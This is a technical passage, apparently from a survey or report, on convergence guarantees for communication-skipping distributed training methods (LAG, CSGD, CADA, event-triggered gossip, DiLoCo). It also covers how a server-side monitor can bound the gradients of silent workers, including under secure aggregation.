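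The rest of the proof combines this with the inequality for one step. Richtárik and colleagues take the average of the local losses instead of their sum, which only changes the scale. Let $G^k$ be the workers' average squared error, and let $\lambda_+$ be a constant such that the workers' average squared gradient change is at most $\lambda_+^2$ times the squared change in the model. The three-point inequality then gives

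$$G^{k+1}\le\zeta\lambda_+^2\,\|\theta^{k+1}-\theta^k\|^2.$$

The Lyapunov function is now the loss gap plus $\frac{\alpha}{2}G^k$. The error term again cancels against the last term of the one-step inequality, this time whenever

$$\alpha\le\frac{1}{\lambda+\lambda_+\sqrt{\zeta}}.$$

If every worker uploads in the first round and $\alpha$ takes its largest allowed value, the average squared gradient norm over $T$ rounds is at most

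$$\frac{2\left(L(\theta^0)-L_{\inf}\right)\left(\lambda+\lambda_+\sqrt{\zeta}\right)}{T},$$

where $L_{\inf}$ is a lower limit for the loss. This is the rate of order $1/T$ for smooth nonconvex losses, meaning smooth losses that need not be bowl-shaped. Apart from the constant, ordinary gradient descent has the same rate.

The constant matters, though, because with $\zeta=25$ and $\lambda_+=\lambda$ the bound is six times the one for ordinary gradient descent. Under the theory, training could therefore take six times as many rounds. If a worker's gradient moves steadily in one direction, the worker sends it every sixth round under this rule. These two factors cancel, so the theorem guarantees no saving in that case. Any saving has to come from converging faster than the bound guarantees, and Richtárik and colleagues tuned their step sizes over a range that reached 2,048 times the theoretical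 value.

Convergence is faster under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition, which requires that

$$\|\nabla L(\theta)\|^2\ge2\mu\left(L(\theta)-L^*\right)$$

for some $\mu>0$, where $L^*$ is the lowest possible loss. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to its minimum, which excludes poor local minima and saddle points. Strongly convex losses satisfy the condition, but so do some losses with many equally good minima. With a slightly smaller step size, the gap to the lowest loss shrinks at least by the factor $1-\alpha\mu$ in every round. Optimization researchers call this a linear rate.

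With $\zeta=25$, $\lambda_+=\lambda$ and $\lambda/\mu=100$, the theorem guarantees that the gap shrinks tenfold in about 1,860 rounds, compared with at most about 230 for ordinary gradient descent.

### Where the papers disagree

The 2018 and 2022 papers give different accounts of LAG's convergence on nonconvex problems. Chen and colleagues state a nonconvex theorem for LAG, in which the smallest squared gradient norm falls faster than $1/K$. Richtárik and colleagues list no general nonconvex rate for LAG. They credit only LENA, a 2021 method by Ghadikolaei, Stich and Jaggi, with such a rate, which is of order $1/T^{2/3}$ and requires all gradients to stay below a fixed size. After a million rounds, $1/T$ is a hundred times smaller than $1/T^{2/3}$.

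This is probably because the LAG theorem only requires that parameters be "chosen properly" and gives no explicit constant. The theorem still establishes convergence for nonconvex losses, so the 2022 contribution is better described as an explicit rate with a simple proof.

Richtárik and colleagues also overlook LAG's limit on uploads from workers with small smoothness constants when they write that no results on skipping exist. The reasoning behind the limit is short. Suppose a worker last uploaded $d$ rounds ago. Its gradient has changed by at most its own smoothness constant $\lambda_m$ times the distance the model has moved since then. The square of that distance is at most $d$ times the sum of the $d$ squared steps. LAG's threshold contains the same squared steps, so if the weights never increase with age, the worker must stay silent whenever

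$$d\,\lambda_m^2\le\frac{\xi_d}{\alpha^2M^2}.$$

A worker that satisfies this uploads at most once in $d+1$ rounds on average.

In the paper's most favorable example, one worker has a very large smoothness constant and the others have small ones. With nine workers and $D=9$, total uploads fall to about a fifth. If the worker with the large constant uploads every round, it can account for more than half of what a monitor receives.

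### Why mini-batch noise keeps triggering uploads

These proofs for LAG and its simplified version assume exact gradients. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CADA*, explain why the rule fails with mini-batches. A worker compares its new gradient with one from an older model, but the two gradients also come from different examples. The expected squared distance between them is at least

$$\frac12\left(\text{noise variance now}+\text{noise variance then}\right)-\left(\text{true gradient change}\right)^2.$$

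As training settles, the true gradient stops changing and the last term goes to zero, but the noise remains, so the distance does not shrink. If the model's steps shrink, the threshold shrinks too, and noise eventually triggers an upload in nearly every round.

A constant step size doesn't solve this. Noise then keeps the model moving, which keeps LAG's threshold above zero. But suppose training has nearly converged, all $M$ workers are uploading, and each has independent noise with variance $\sigma^2/B$. The noise in the total gradient has an expected squared norm of $M\sigma^2/B$. LAG divides this by $M^2$, so its squared threshold is about $\sigma^2/(MB)$. The expected squared distance between two of one worker's gradients is $2\sigma^2/B$, which is $2M$ times the squared threshold.

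With ten workers and the weight of $1/60$ from the CSGD experiments, the ratio is 1,200. This explains why the LAG test saved almost no communication on ResNet-18 when Li and colleagues ran it without a noise allowance.

This failure is convenient for a monitor because workers keep uploading. A designer who wants to reduce traffic has to handle the noise another way.

### Growing the batch

CSGD relies on growing batches and a shrinking noise allowance. Its Lyapunov function again adds recent activity to the loss gap, this time the squared norms of the last $D$ total gradients. Under the PŁ condition, its expected value shrinks by a factor of $1-\frac13\mu\alpha$ per round, apart from terms added by the noise and the allowance. If both terms shrink faster than this factor, they don't slow the linear rate. Without the PŁ condition, the smallest squared gradient norm still falls faster than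 $1/K$, with high probability.

Growing the batches requires more computation. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the desired accuracy, but the total number of gradient evaluations is inversely proportional to the remaining error. In the least-squares experiment, batches started at one example and grew by 10% per round. Without a cap, the batch at round 170 would contain about 11 million examples.

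The guarantee that each worker uploads at most once in $D$ rounds also requires a large first batch, of size at least

$$\frac{6M^2S}{\delta\,\sigma^0}\cdot\frac{1-\eta_1}{(1-\eta_2)^D\,(\eta_1-\eta_2)}.$$

$S$ is the sum of the workers' limits on the gradient variance of a single example, and $\sigma^0$ is the initial noise allowance. The rates $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ set how fast the batch grows and the allowance shrinks, and $\delta$ is the accepted probability of failure. For the settings of the least-squares experiment, using the variance at its solution (0.001) and a failure probability of 5%, the formula requires a first batch of about three million examples, but Li and colleagues started with one example. They acknowledge that uploads were more frequent than expected from the theorem.

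The theorem also doesn't cover the ResNet-18 experiment, because the batch stopped growing at 64 examples. Its savings are useful evidence but have no guarantee.

### Comparing two models on the same examples

CADA instead removes most of the noise from the comparison. In its simpler version, a worker computes two gradients on a new mini-batch, one at the current model and one at the model from its last upload, and skips the upload if they are close. Random sampling of examples affects both gradients in nearly the same way, so their difference shrinks as the model converges. LASG, which Chen, Sun and Yin developed for training without Adam, uses the same idea.

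Take an example with input $a$, target $b$ and loss $\frac12(a\theta-b)^2$. Its gradient is $a(a\theta-b)$. Between an old model $\hat\theta$ and the current one, the gradient on this example changes by

$$a(a\theta-b)-a(a\hat\theta-b)=a^2(\theta-\hat\theta).$$

The target has disappeared, and the difference is zero if the model hasn't moved.

The other version of CADA compares the current model with a snapshot that all workers refresh at regular intervals. Each worker computes the difference between the two models' gradients on its new batch and compares it with the difference stored from its last upload. This resembles variance reduction, a standard technique for making noisy gradients more accurate, but avoids the repeated passes over all the data that the technique normally needs.

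Both versions double the number of gradient computations per round. The worker also needs access to an older copy of the model, which takes another 144 GB for the 72-billion-parameter example. In the experiments, CADA needed so few rounds that it still used less computation than most of the alternatives, though on logistic regression it used more than ordinary Adam.

The Adam optimizer keeps running averages of each gradient entry and of its square. It uses the first average to choose the direction of the step and the second to scale it, so a stale gradient affects both averages for many rounds. CADA's Lyapunov function needs extra terms for these averages. Its convergence proof also assumes that no mini-batch gradient exceeds a fixed size, and that a worker uploads once its last upload is $D$ rounds old, even if the comparison would let it skip the upload. $D$ was 100 for logistic regression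 and 50 for neural networks.

With a step size proportional to $1/\sqrt K$, the average squared gradient norm over $K$ rounds falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$, so making it ten times smaller may take a hundred times as many rounds. This is the usual rate for Adam, so the slowdown compared with LAG comes from noisy gradients rather than from skipping communication. Under the PŁ condition and with a suitably decreasing step size, the loss gap falls in proportion to $1/K$.

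The experiments used ten workers. On MNIST, CADA needed about 60% fewer uploads than a method that takes several local steps and then averages the results. On CIFAR-10, using a network of about 270,000 parameters, CADA was only competitive.

CADA changes what a monitor can infer from silence, because the worker now compares the gradients of two models on one mini-batch instead of comparing its new gradient with the one the server holds. In the example above, suppose that $a=1$, both models are 0, and the target changes from 0 to 100. The gradient changes from 0 to $-100$, but the comparison gives zero because the model hasn't moved, so the worker stays silent. The current mini-batch gradient can therefore be any distance from the stale one during silence, and a designer who needs a silence radius around each mini-batch gradient can't get it from this test. The forced upload every $D$ rounds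 does give a monitor a limit on how long silence can last.

### Convergence without a server

In event-triggered gossip, an outdated message contains a model instead of a gradient. This changes the mathematics in one important respect. If $\bar\theta^t$ is the average of all the workers' models and $\bar g^t$ their average gradient, then

$$\bar\theta^{t+1}=\bar\theta^t-\alpha\bar g^t+\bar e^t,\qquad\|\bar e^t\|\le\tau_t,$$

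where $\tau_t$ is the trigger threshold. In LAG, the step size multiplies the error along with the rest of the gradient. Here the error goes directly into the model, so a smaller step size doesn't reduce it. The bound that Zhai and colleagues prove even contains the average of $\tau_t^2$ divided by the step size.

This explains why a constant threshold leaves a lasting error. If the threshold falls in proportion to $1/t$, the average squared gradient norm falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, as in ordinary stochastic training. A threshold proportional to $1/\sqrt t$ slows this rate by only a logarithmic factor.

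The theorem also requires that the weights workers use to average each other's models be symmetric and let information spread through the whole network. Both the mini-batch noise and the differences between the workers' true gradients must have bounded variance. The step size must be small. With 20 workers, a step size below about $1/(40\lambda)$ is sufficient, unless information spreads slowly, in which case it must be smaller still. The experiments used a constant threshold, so only the weaker guarantee with a lasting error could apply to them.

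Zhai and colleagues describe their result as the first convergence bound for event-triggered learning with nonconvex losses. That claim is too broad, because CADA already had such a bound for training with a server. George and Gurram (2019), in *Distributed Deep Learning with Event-Triggered Communication*, had also studied nonconvex training without a server. They tie the threshold to a shrinking step size and give conditions under which training converges in the long run. The threshold then shrinks to zero along with the step size, so the designer doesn't have to choose a separate schedule for it.

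### A checklist, and what convergence leaves open

All of these analyses assume smoothness. The table lists the main further conditions.

| Method | Gradients | Check that | Guarantee without the PŁ condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAG | Exact | The step size and weights satisfy a joint condition | Smallest squared gradient norm falls faster than $1/K$ |
| Simplified LAG | Exact | The step size is at most $1/(\lambda+\lambda_+\sqrt\zeta)$ | Average squared gradient norm falls like $1/T$ |
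| CSGD | Mini-batch | Noise variance has a limit, the first batch is large and batches keep growing | Smallest squared gradient norm falls faster than $1/K$, with high probability |
| CADA | Mini-batch | Gradients have a maximum size and workers upload at least every $D$ rounds | Average squared gradient norm falls like $1/\sqrt K$ |
| Event-triggered gossip | Mini-batch | The network mixes well, noise and differences between workers have limits, and the threshold falls like $1/t$ | Average squared gradient norm falls like $1/\sqrt T$ |

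The proofs also assume that every worker applies the rule correctly and every message arrives. If a worker stays silent when it should upload, its error can be arbitrarily large and the proof no longer holds. In the methods with a server, each worker must compute its gradient on the model the server has just sent, so the theorems don't cover workers that take 30 local steps before uploading, as in Lidin and colleagues' training run.

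Large neural networks are unlikely to meet even the smoothness condition exactly. A loss as simple as $\frac12(uv-1)^2$, with parameters $u$ and $v$, has no single smoothness constant because its curvature grows without limit as the parameters grow. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) still lists optimization for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems, as a direction for future work.

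Even when every condition holds, the guarantee is fairly weak. Without the PŁ condition, a small gradient can occur at a good minimum, a poor one or a saddle point. The bound also covers only the best round or the average over all rounds, whereas developers usually release the model from the last round.

The PŁ condition guarantees a low loss but doesn't determine which low-loss model training reaches, and skipping uploads can change which one it is. For example, one worker might minimize the earlier loss $\frac12(uv-1)^2$ with a step size of 0.25, starting from $(u,v)=(2,0)$. If it uploads in every round, the model reaches $(2,\,0.5)$ after one step and stays there because the loss is zero. Under the simplified LAG rule with $\zeta=2$, the worker skips its upload at that point and the server reuses the old gradient. The model overshoots, and after more uploads and skips it settles near $(1.465,\,0.683)$,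 where the loss is also zero.

The step size in this example is larger than the theorem allows, and a smaller one brings the two end points closer together. In linear least squares, the end points would be the same, because all the gradients lie in one fixed subspace whether or not the worker skips uploads. Neural networks are not linear in their parameters, so this guarantee does not apply to them. If the model's output on some other input depends only on $u$, the two trained models give different outputs on that input despite having the same training loss.

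## Working out what the server knows about a silent worker

Convergence proofs bound the combined error of all the workers, but a monitor usually has to assess each worker separately. When a worker sends nothing, the monitor still has that worker's stale gradient and the fact that the trigger rule did not call for an upload. Together, these narrow the range of possible values for the gradient the worker did not send, sometimes enough to rule out an alarm.

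### Why a missing message is evidence

A silent worker's new gradient $g$ lies within the silence radius $r$ of its stale gradient $\hat g$:

$$\|g-\hat g\|\le r.$$

This follows only if the server knows the rule and its current threshold, the worker follows the rule, and the network has not lost a message. If any of these conditions fails, $g$ could have any value. The inference therefore doesn't work for the simplified LAG rule, whose threshold the server can't compute, or for CADA, which has no such radius.

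Control engineers use the term "negative information" for what can be inferred when no message arrives. Trimpe (2016), in *Predictive and Self Triggering for Event-based State Estimation*, notes that it depends on perfect communication and leaves it unused to keep the estimator simple. Without a new message, that estimator extrapolates from the last one it received.

An estimator can ignore negative information and still be accurate, because the trigger limits the error either way. In the 2017 paper, Trimpe compares an event-based estimator with one that receives every measurement. If no data are lost and both start from the same estimate, the gap between them never exceeds

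$$\frac{m}{1-\rho}\,\|L\|\,\delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the trigger threshold, $L$ determines how strongly a measurement corrects the estimate, and $m$ and $\rho<1$ describe how fast the full-communication estimator forgets an error. With $m=1$, $\rho=0.9$, $\|L\|=0.5$ and $\delta=1$, the gap is at most 5. It can exceed the threshold because small omissions add up before the estimator forgets them.

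Trimpe suggests handling lost messages with acknowledgments and retransmissions. In distributed training, a worker could also send a few bytes in each round when it has nothing to upload, a negligible amount of data next to a 144 GB gradient. The server could then tell a skipped upload from a crash or a broken connection.

### Keeping a set of possible values

Set-membership estimation describes an unknown quantity by a region that is certain to contain it, without assigning probabilities. Zheng, Shi and Chen (2022), in *Event-triggered Observability*, apply it to a sensor that follows send-on-delta. In each round their estimator does the following:

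1. It takes the region from the previous round, moves it as the system would move, and enlarges it by the largest possible disturbance.
2. It builds another region from the sensor's messages. A received reading gives a very narrow range, and a missing one gives the whole range in which the sensor would have stayed silent.
3. It keeps the overlap of the two regions.

The regions are ellipsoids. The overlap of two ellipsoids usually isn't an ellipsoid, so the estimator encloses it in a slightly larger one. This loses some precision but never excludes the true value.

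In their simulation, the state consisted of two numbers, and the sensor measured their average with some error. It transmitted when the reading had moved by more than about 0.77 since the last transmission, which happened in 44.7% of rounds. The estimate was on average 1.23 away from the true state, which is fairly accurate given that a disturbance could move the state by up to 2.24 in a single round. The true state stayed inside the computed ellipsoid throughout. The theoretical limit on the ellipsoid's size was much looser than necessary, allowing it to extend almost 24 units from its center.

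Zheng and colleagues don't report how much worse the estimate would be without negative information. *Cooperative Robot Localization Using Event-triggered Estimation* (Ouimet, Iglesias and colleagues, 2018) does make this comparison. It simulated three robots in a line that measured their own positions and their distances to their neighbors. A robot sent a measurement only if it differed by more than 0.75 from a prediction that the receiver could also make. The robots sent about 10% of their measurements, and their estimates were not much worse than those of a central filter that received every measurement. When the middle robot ignored the missing messages, its uncertainty was clearly larger. The method treats every missing message as a sign that the measurement was close to the prediction, which is wrong if the message was sent but lost. Ouimet and colleagues also simulated lost messages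 and found the method reasonably reliable only under certain circumstances.

Taking the overlap of two regions can also shrink the ball around a stale gradient. Suppose a worker computes exact gradients, its smoothness constant is 2, and the model has moved by 0.03 since its last upload. Its gradient has then changed by at most 0.06. If the silence radius is 0.129, the server can use 0.06 instead, because both balls have the same center and their overlap is the smaller one. As with LAG's server-side test, this requires a valid smoothness constant.

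### Weighing the possibilities

A Bayesian estimator assigns probabilities to the possible values instead of only listing them. As Trimpe explained in 2015, it treats a missing message like any other data, except that it learns a range instead of a number. If $H$ is the set of readings that the sensor would not send, the probability of silence when the true state is $x$ is

$$P(\text{silence}\mid x)=\int_H p(y\mid x)\,dy.$$

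*Improved event-based particle filtering in resource-constrained remote state estimation* (Ruuskanen and Cervin, 2022) uses this formula to weight many guesses about the state, called particles. When no message arrives, guesses that would probably have caused one lose weight. Without this step, the guesses spread out further in every silent round, in some systems without limit.

How much the server learns from silence depends on what it expected. Suppose it expects one number to change by a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the worker stays silent for changes of up to 1 in either direction. The probability of silence is then 68%, and a silent round reduces the standard deviation of the server's estimate of the change to 0.54. If the server had expected a standard deviation of 0.2, silence would have been almost certain, and the server would have learned practically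 nothing from it.

Probabilities can also account for lost messages. If the network loses 5% of messages in the first example, there is about a 2.3% chance that the change was larger than 1 in a silent round. A monitor can use this estimate, but silence no longer guarantees that the change was at most 1.

A server can overestimate how much it learns from repeated silence. Schmitt and Noack (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Innovation-based Stochastic and Deterministic Event Triggers*, study a simple filter that treats every missing message as a new, imprecise measurement. When the trigger has a fixed threshold, the filter becomes overconfident once the sensor transmits in fewer than about 10% of rounds, because errors in successive silent rounds are related. For example, if the threshold is 1 and a reading stays exactly 0.9 away from the last one sent, the sensor stays silent for as long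 as this lasts, and ten silent rounds provide no more information about the reading than one does. A filter that counted them as ten independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1, would end up with a standard deviation of 0.32 around the wrong value.

This matters for LAG, which needed less than 2% of the usual uploads in its logistic regression. At such rates, a monitor shouldn't become more confident about a worker just because the worker has been silent for a long time. Schmitt and Noack avoid the problem with a second estimator, which simulates thousands of possible states and discards those that would have triggered a message. This estimator stayed reliable at low transmission rates when it had enough samples, but it needed more computing and storage.

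They also examine triggers that involve chance. In the standard version, a sensor whose reading is $z$ thresholds away from the reference value stays silent with probability $e^{-z^2/2}$, which is 14% at two thresholds and 1% at three. A silent round therefore no longer rules out any reading. But the sensor draws a new random number every round, so the evidence accumulates. A reading that stays two thresholds away goes unsent for five rounds in a row only about once in 22,000 cases. For the same amount of communication, a fixed threshold leaves smaller errors on average. It also seems the better choice for a monitor that has to rule out an alarm in every round.

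None of these estimators would work directly on a gradient with 72 billion entries. Ruuskanen and Cervin list poor performance in high dimensions among the known weaknesses of particle filters, and the matrix describing a single ellipsoid would have $(72\times10^9)^2$ entries. A ball needs only a center and a radius, so it is the realistic option at this scale.

### Turning the ball into a limit on the monitor's score

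A monitor generally reduces each upload to a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches some threshold $a$. The simplest score is a projection, which measures how far the gradient points in a direction of interest. If $u$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the score is the inner product $s(g)=\langle u,g\rangle$. For a silent worker, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$|s(g)-s(\hat g)|=|\langle u,\,g-\hat g\rangle|\le\|u\|\,\|g-\hat g\|\le r.$$

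The unseen score is therefore within $r$ of the last score the monitor computed. This range can't be narrowed without further information, because the whole change could point along $u$.

Suppose the last upload from one of the nine workers in the earlier example had a projection of 0.20. Under CSGD without its noise allowance, the radius is 0.129, so the current projection lies between 0.071 and 0.329. This rules out an alarm at 0.40 but not one at 0.30. Under LAG, the radius is 1.0 and the range is $-0.80$ to 1.20, which rules out neither. For silence to rule out an alarm at 0.30, the radius would have to be below 0.10, which in this example means reducing CSGD's weight $w$ from $1/60$ to less than $1/100$.

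The range doesn't widen during a long silence if the threshold stays the same. In each round the worker compares its new gradient with the last one it uploaded, so small changes can't add up unnoticed to a large one.

Other scores need a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the score can change. A number $K$ is a Lipschitz constant of the score $s$ if

$$|s(g)-s(g')|\le K\,\|g-g'\|$$

for any two gradients $g$ and $g'$. Silence then limits the score to $s(\hat g)\pm Kr$, and it rules out an alarm whenever

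$$s(\hat g)+Kr<a.$$

A projection onto a unit direction has $K=1$, and so does the norm of the gradient. The maximum of many such projections also has $K=1$, so a monitor can track a thousand directions at once without widening the range. If a score has $K=5$, the radius of 0.129 gives a range of $\pm0.645$.

Some common scores, such as cosine similarity, have no overall Lipschitz constant. Cosine similarity is the projection divided by the gradient's norm, so it measures only direction, and a tiny change can reverse the direction of a gradient near zero. If $\hat g$ is longer than $r$, the direction can have turned by at most $\arcsin(r/\|\hat g\|)$. For a stale gradient of norm 1, this is about 7 degrees with the CSGD radius. With the LAG radius of 1.0, the gradient could have vanished or turned by almost 90 degrees.

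All these ranges apply to the gradient that the worker tested and could have sent. With mini-batches, this is the noisy gradient, not the average over all the worker's data. The radius must also include the noise allowance. With the initial allowance from the ResNet-18 experiment, a projection of 0.20 would be almost useless as a starting point. Whether real networks have scores with a small enough $K$ is a separate question.

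### How far the total can be off

As in the nine-worker example, the errors of $M$ workers can add up to at most $Mr$ in the aggregate gradient. Let $G$ be the root mean square of the norms of the last $D$ aggregate gradients. With equal weights that add up to $w$ and no noise allowance, LAG and CSGD both have the radius $r=\sqrt w\,G/M$. Multiplying by $M$ gives

$$\|e\|\le\sqrt w\,G,$$

so the number of workers cancels out.

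| Rule, without noise allowance | Total weight $w$ | Largest error relative to $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| CSGD | 1/60 | 12.9% |
| LAG, worker-side test, as run | 1 | 100% |
| LAG, server-side test, as run | 10 | 316% |

The last figure comes from the settings in Chen and colleagues' experiments. The actual error was probably far smaller, because the server-side test is so conservative. Convergence depends on the actual errors, so training can work well even when the limit is useless to a monitor.

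The limits also assume that all the errors point in the same direction. If nine silent workers each have an error of the full radius, but the errors are perpendicular to one another, the total is only three times the radius, or 4.3% of $G$ for CSGD and 33% for LAG. The total should be roughly this size when the workers have unrelated data, but it could be larger if several workers have similar data or cooperate.

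CSGD's figure of 12.9% is accurate only once the noise allowance $\sigma^k$ has faded, because the full limit on the error is $\sqrt{wG^2+\sigma^k}$. In the ResNet-18 experiment by Li and colleagues, the allowance alone still permits an error of about 8 in the aggregate at round 40,000. The aggregate gradient would need a norm of about 63 for the $wG^2$ term to contribute as much.

### What enters the model

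Under LAG with a server, the difference that a silent worker withholds never enters the model. If a worker's projection has risen from 0.20 to 0.32 and the worker stays silent, the server takes its next step with 0.20, although a monitor would have read 0.32 if the worker had uploaded.

An unseen gradient is therefore less worrying than it seems if the monitor only has to protect the shared model. It matters more if the monitor must also notice what a worker is doing, for example that its data have started to include something forbidden. The rise from 0.20 to 0.32 might have been the first sign of that. Gossip training is different because each worker has its own model, which keeps any change the worker hasn't broadcast.

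The server, however, applies the stale gradient again in every silent round. If a worker uploads once and then stays silent for ten rounds, the server applies that upload 11 times. With a step size of 0.1 and a projection of 0.20, the upload moves the model by $11\times0.1\times0.20=0.22$ along the monitored direction, instead of the 0.02 from a single application. If a monitor reads each upload only once, its alarm threshold should account for these repeated applications.

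This also changes what the server must do when it finds a harmful upload late. If LAG's server only blocks the worker, the worker's last gradient stays in the running total and the server applies it in every remaining round. The server must also subtract that stale gradient from the total. Subtracting it stops the harm but doesn't undo the steps the server has already taken. Adding those steps back to the model is only a rough correction, since the other workers have meanwhile computed gradients on the affected model. Going back to a copy saved before the upload is safer, though it discards the training done since then.

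Rejecting a single upload can also cause the monitor to miss an alarm. Consider one direction again, where the worker's gradient was 0.20 at its last upload and the radius is 0.129. The gradient rises to 0.50, so the worker uploads the difference of 0.30, and the monitor rejects it. Unless the server tells the worker about the rejection, the worker now compares new gradients with 0.50, so it stays silent when its gradient reaches 0.55. If the monitor still uses 0.20 as the center, it computes an upper limit of 0.329 on the projection and misses the alarm at 0.40. To avoid this, the monitor has to record both the last gradient the worker sent, to compute the limit on the score, and the part of it the server accepted, to remove the worker's contribution.

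### What the server has to log

LAG provides neither record, because its server keeps only the running total. The old models stored for the server-side test show how old a worker's gradient is, but not what it contained. CSGD's server keeps every worker's last gradient, so its monitor can start from those gradients.

A monitor for LAG needs its own log, starting with each worker's first full gradient. The log should also include the silence radius of every round, or the model steps needed to compute it. Otherwise, nobody can later reconstruct what a silent round ruled out.

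If the monitor only needs projections, its log can be very small. The projection of a sum is the sum of the projections, so the monitor can add $\langle u,\delta_m\rangle$ to a running total whenever worker $m$ uploads. A hundred fixed directions take a hundred numbers per worker, compared with 144 GB for a full gradient of the 72-billion-parameter model. But the server needs each worker's full gradient to remove that worker from the aggregate, or to check a direction that nobody thought of in advance. Keeping every upload instead would take far more space. At 144 GB each, the 584 uploads from LAG's logistic regression would fill 84 TB.

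It seems sensible to keep the latest full gradient from every worker on disk, along with occasional copies of the model, and to store only projections of older uploads. The 1.3 TB of storage for nine workers costs little compared with training such a model.

### When secure aggregation hides the uploads

Everything so far assumes the server can read individual uploads. Some systems prevent this because a gradient can reveal private training data. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the uploads but not the individual uploads. Keith Bonawitz and colleagues published the best-known protocol in 2017. Each pair of workers agrees on a secret random mask, which one adds to its upload and the other subtracts.

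Suppose three workers want to upload 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Workers 1 and 2 share the mask 7, workers 1 and 3 share $-4$, and workers 2 and 3 share 5. The worker with the lower number adds the mask:

| Worker | Upload | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | $+7-4$ | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.3 | $-7+5$ | $-1.7$ |
| 3 | 0.5 | $+4-5$ | $-0.5$ |
| Sum | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The masks cancel in the sum. Real protocols use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed number, so each masked upload looks completely random.

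LAG works surprisingly well with secure aggregation, since its server only needs the sum of the differences. Silent workers are harder to handle, because if a worker skips its upload, the masks it shares with others don't cancel. The protocol can recover, because the workers give each other encrypted backups of the secrets behind their masks, but recovery takes extra messages. A silent worker could instead send a masked zero, which would hide its silence but take as much bandwidth as a real upload. The most efficient solution is probably for workers to announce first whether they will upload, and for only those that will upload to share masks.

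Even then, the sum hides little when few workers upload, and if only one does, the sum is its upload. Rules that skip most uploads will often produce such rounds, so the server would have to wait for a minimum number of uploads or accept less privacy. If it waits, a worker may be silent even though its trigger has fired, so the server can't infer from silence that the trigger didn't fire unless it knows which workers are waiting to upload.

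A monitor mainly loses the center of each ball. The server may know that a silent worker's gradient is within 0.129 of its last upload, but it has never seen that upload and can only score the total. If nine workers have a total projection of 1.8, each may be at 0.20, or one may be at 0.60 and the other eight at 0.15. An alarm at 0.40 for individual workers would catch the second case, but the server can't tell the two cases apart because the total is the same.

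Cryptographic proofs can restore part of this check. A worker sends a commitment, which is like a sealed copy of its upload that it can't change later. It then proves that the sealed numbers lie within a permitted range, without revealing them. RoFL, a system that Hidde Lycklama and colleagues presented in 2023, uses such range proofs to limit the size of each hidden upload. This prevents a single worker from dominating the sum, but does little to restrict the upload's direction. If the limit on the norm is 3, the projection can still be anywhere between $-3$ and 3.

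In principle, a worker could also prove that its projection is below 0.40, because a projection is a weighted sum of the sealed numbers. With commitments that the server can add up, a worker could prove the same about its stale gradient after each upload. The server would then have an upper limit on the hidden score and could add the silence radius to it. If the worker has proved that its last projection was at most 0.20, silence under CSGD again rules out an alarm at 0.40. However, the work grows with the number of entries, and researchers have mostly tested such systems on networks that are tiny compared with a large language model. Complicated scores also take much more computation to prove than sums.

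Trusted hardware is a more flexible solution. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't read, and can sign a statement identifying the program running there. The workers check this statement, then send encrypted uploads to the protected program. It decrypts them, keeps the log, computes every worker's score and releases only the total and any alarms. The monitor can then use the same silence radius and scores as before.

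However, this requires everyone to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security, and attackers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such protected areas. The workers will also want to know what the program does with their uploads before they agree to it. If the organizers publish the code, a dishonest worker can study the monitor's test, including the alarm threshold. The organizers could keep some of the test directions secret, but the workers would then have to trust that those directions don't extract private data.

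## Finding out what reaches the server when large language models are trained

A silence radius is useful only if a worker tests its gradient after every training step and the server has the rule for that test. Large language model training rarely works this way. Workers usually take many steps on their own copies of the model and then upload on a fixed schedule, regardless of how much has changed. Silence is therefore rare and usually means that something has gone wrong, but each upload leaves out far more than a single gradient would.

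### Why large runs don't use a trigger at every step

Mini-batch noise is the main obstacle because it would cause an upload after nearly every step. Limited bandwidth makes this worse. A full upload would take a participant in Covenant-72B 2.9 hours, so even if a trigger skipped 98% of uploads, the participant would spend about 105 minutes uploading for every 20 minutes of training. LAG skipped that many only on a small logistic regression.

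Data centers have much faster networks, but their software requires every worker to take part. It usually combines gradients with an all-reduce, in which workers pass partial sums to one another until all have the total. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, point out that in standard training every copy of the model must participate in every step, so one failure can stall them all. A worker with nothing new to send could contribute zeros, but these take as much bandwidth as a gradient. An all-reduce is also a poor place for a monitor because most messages are already sums over several workers.

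A trigger also needs a 144 GB copy of the last upload. Participants in Covenant-72B already stored a buffer of unsent updates with the same number of entries, but they needed it only once per round. Lidin and colleagues moved this buffer out of the graphics processors' memory during the local steps and swapped it back in for communication. A trigger checked at every step would need its copy 30 times as often.

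Other large runs over the internet also follow fixed schedules. INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, synchronized every 100 steps. Psyche Consilience, with 40 billion, compresses its updates heavily and sends them after every step.

### Adding up many local steps

In 2023, Arthur Douillard and others at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, the method on which many of these runs build. Each of $M$ workers starts a round with the shared model $\theta^t$ and takes $H$ local steps, usually with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. It then uploads its pseudo-gradient, the difference between the model it received and the model it now has:

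$$\Delta_m^t=\theta^t-\theta_m^{t,H}.$$

The server averages the pseudo-gradients into $\bar\Delta^t$ and takes an outer step with momentum:

$$v^t=\beta v^{t-1}+\bar\Delta^t,\qquad \theta^{t+1}=\theta^t-\eta\left(\bar\Delta^t+\beta v^t\right).$$

The momentum $v$ matters for the quality of the model. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (Sarfi, Thérien et al., 2025) reports that removing it in a 512-million-parameter test raised the loss from 2.760 to 2.868. Momentum also spreads the effect of each upload over many rounds. With $\beta=0.9$, a common setting, an average update eventually moves the model by $10\eta\bar\Delta$. If a monitor finds a harmful upload late, the server has to remove that upload's contribution from the momentum as well as block the worker.

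If $s_h$ is the change that a worker makes to its model in local step $h$, the pseudo-gradient is simply

$$\Delta_m=-\sum_{h=1}^{H}s_h.$$

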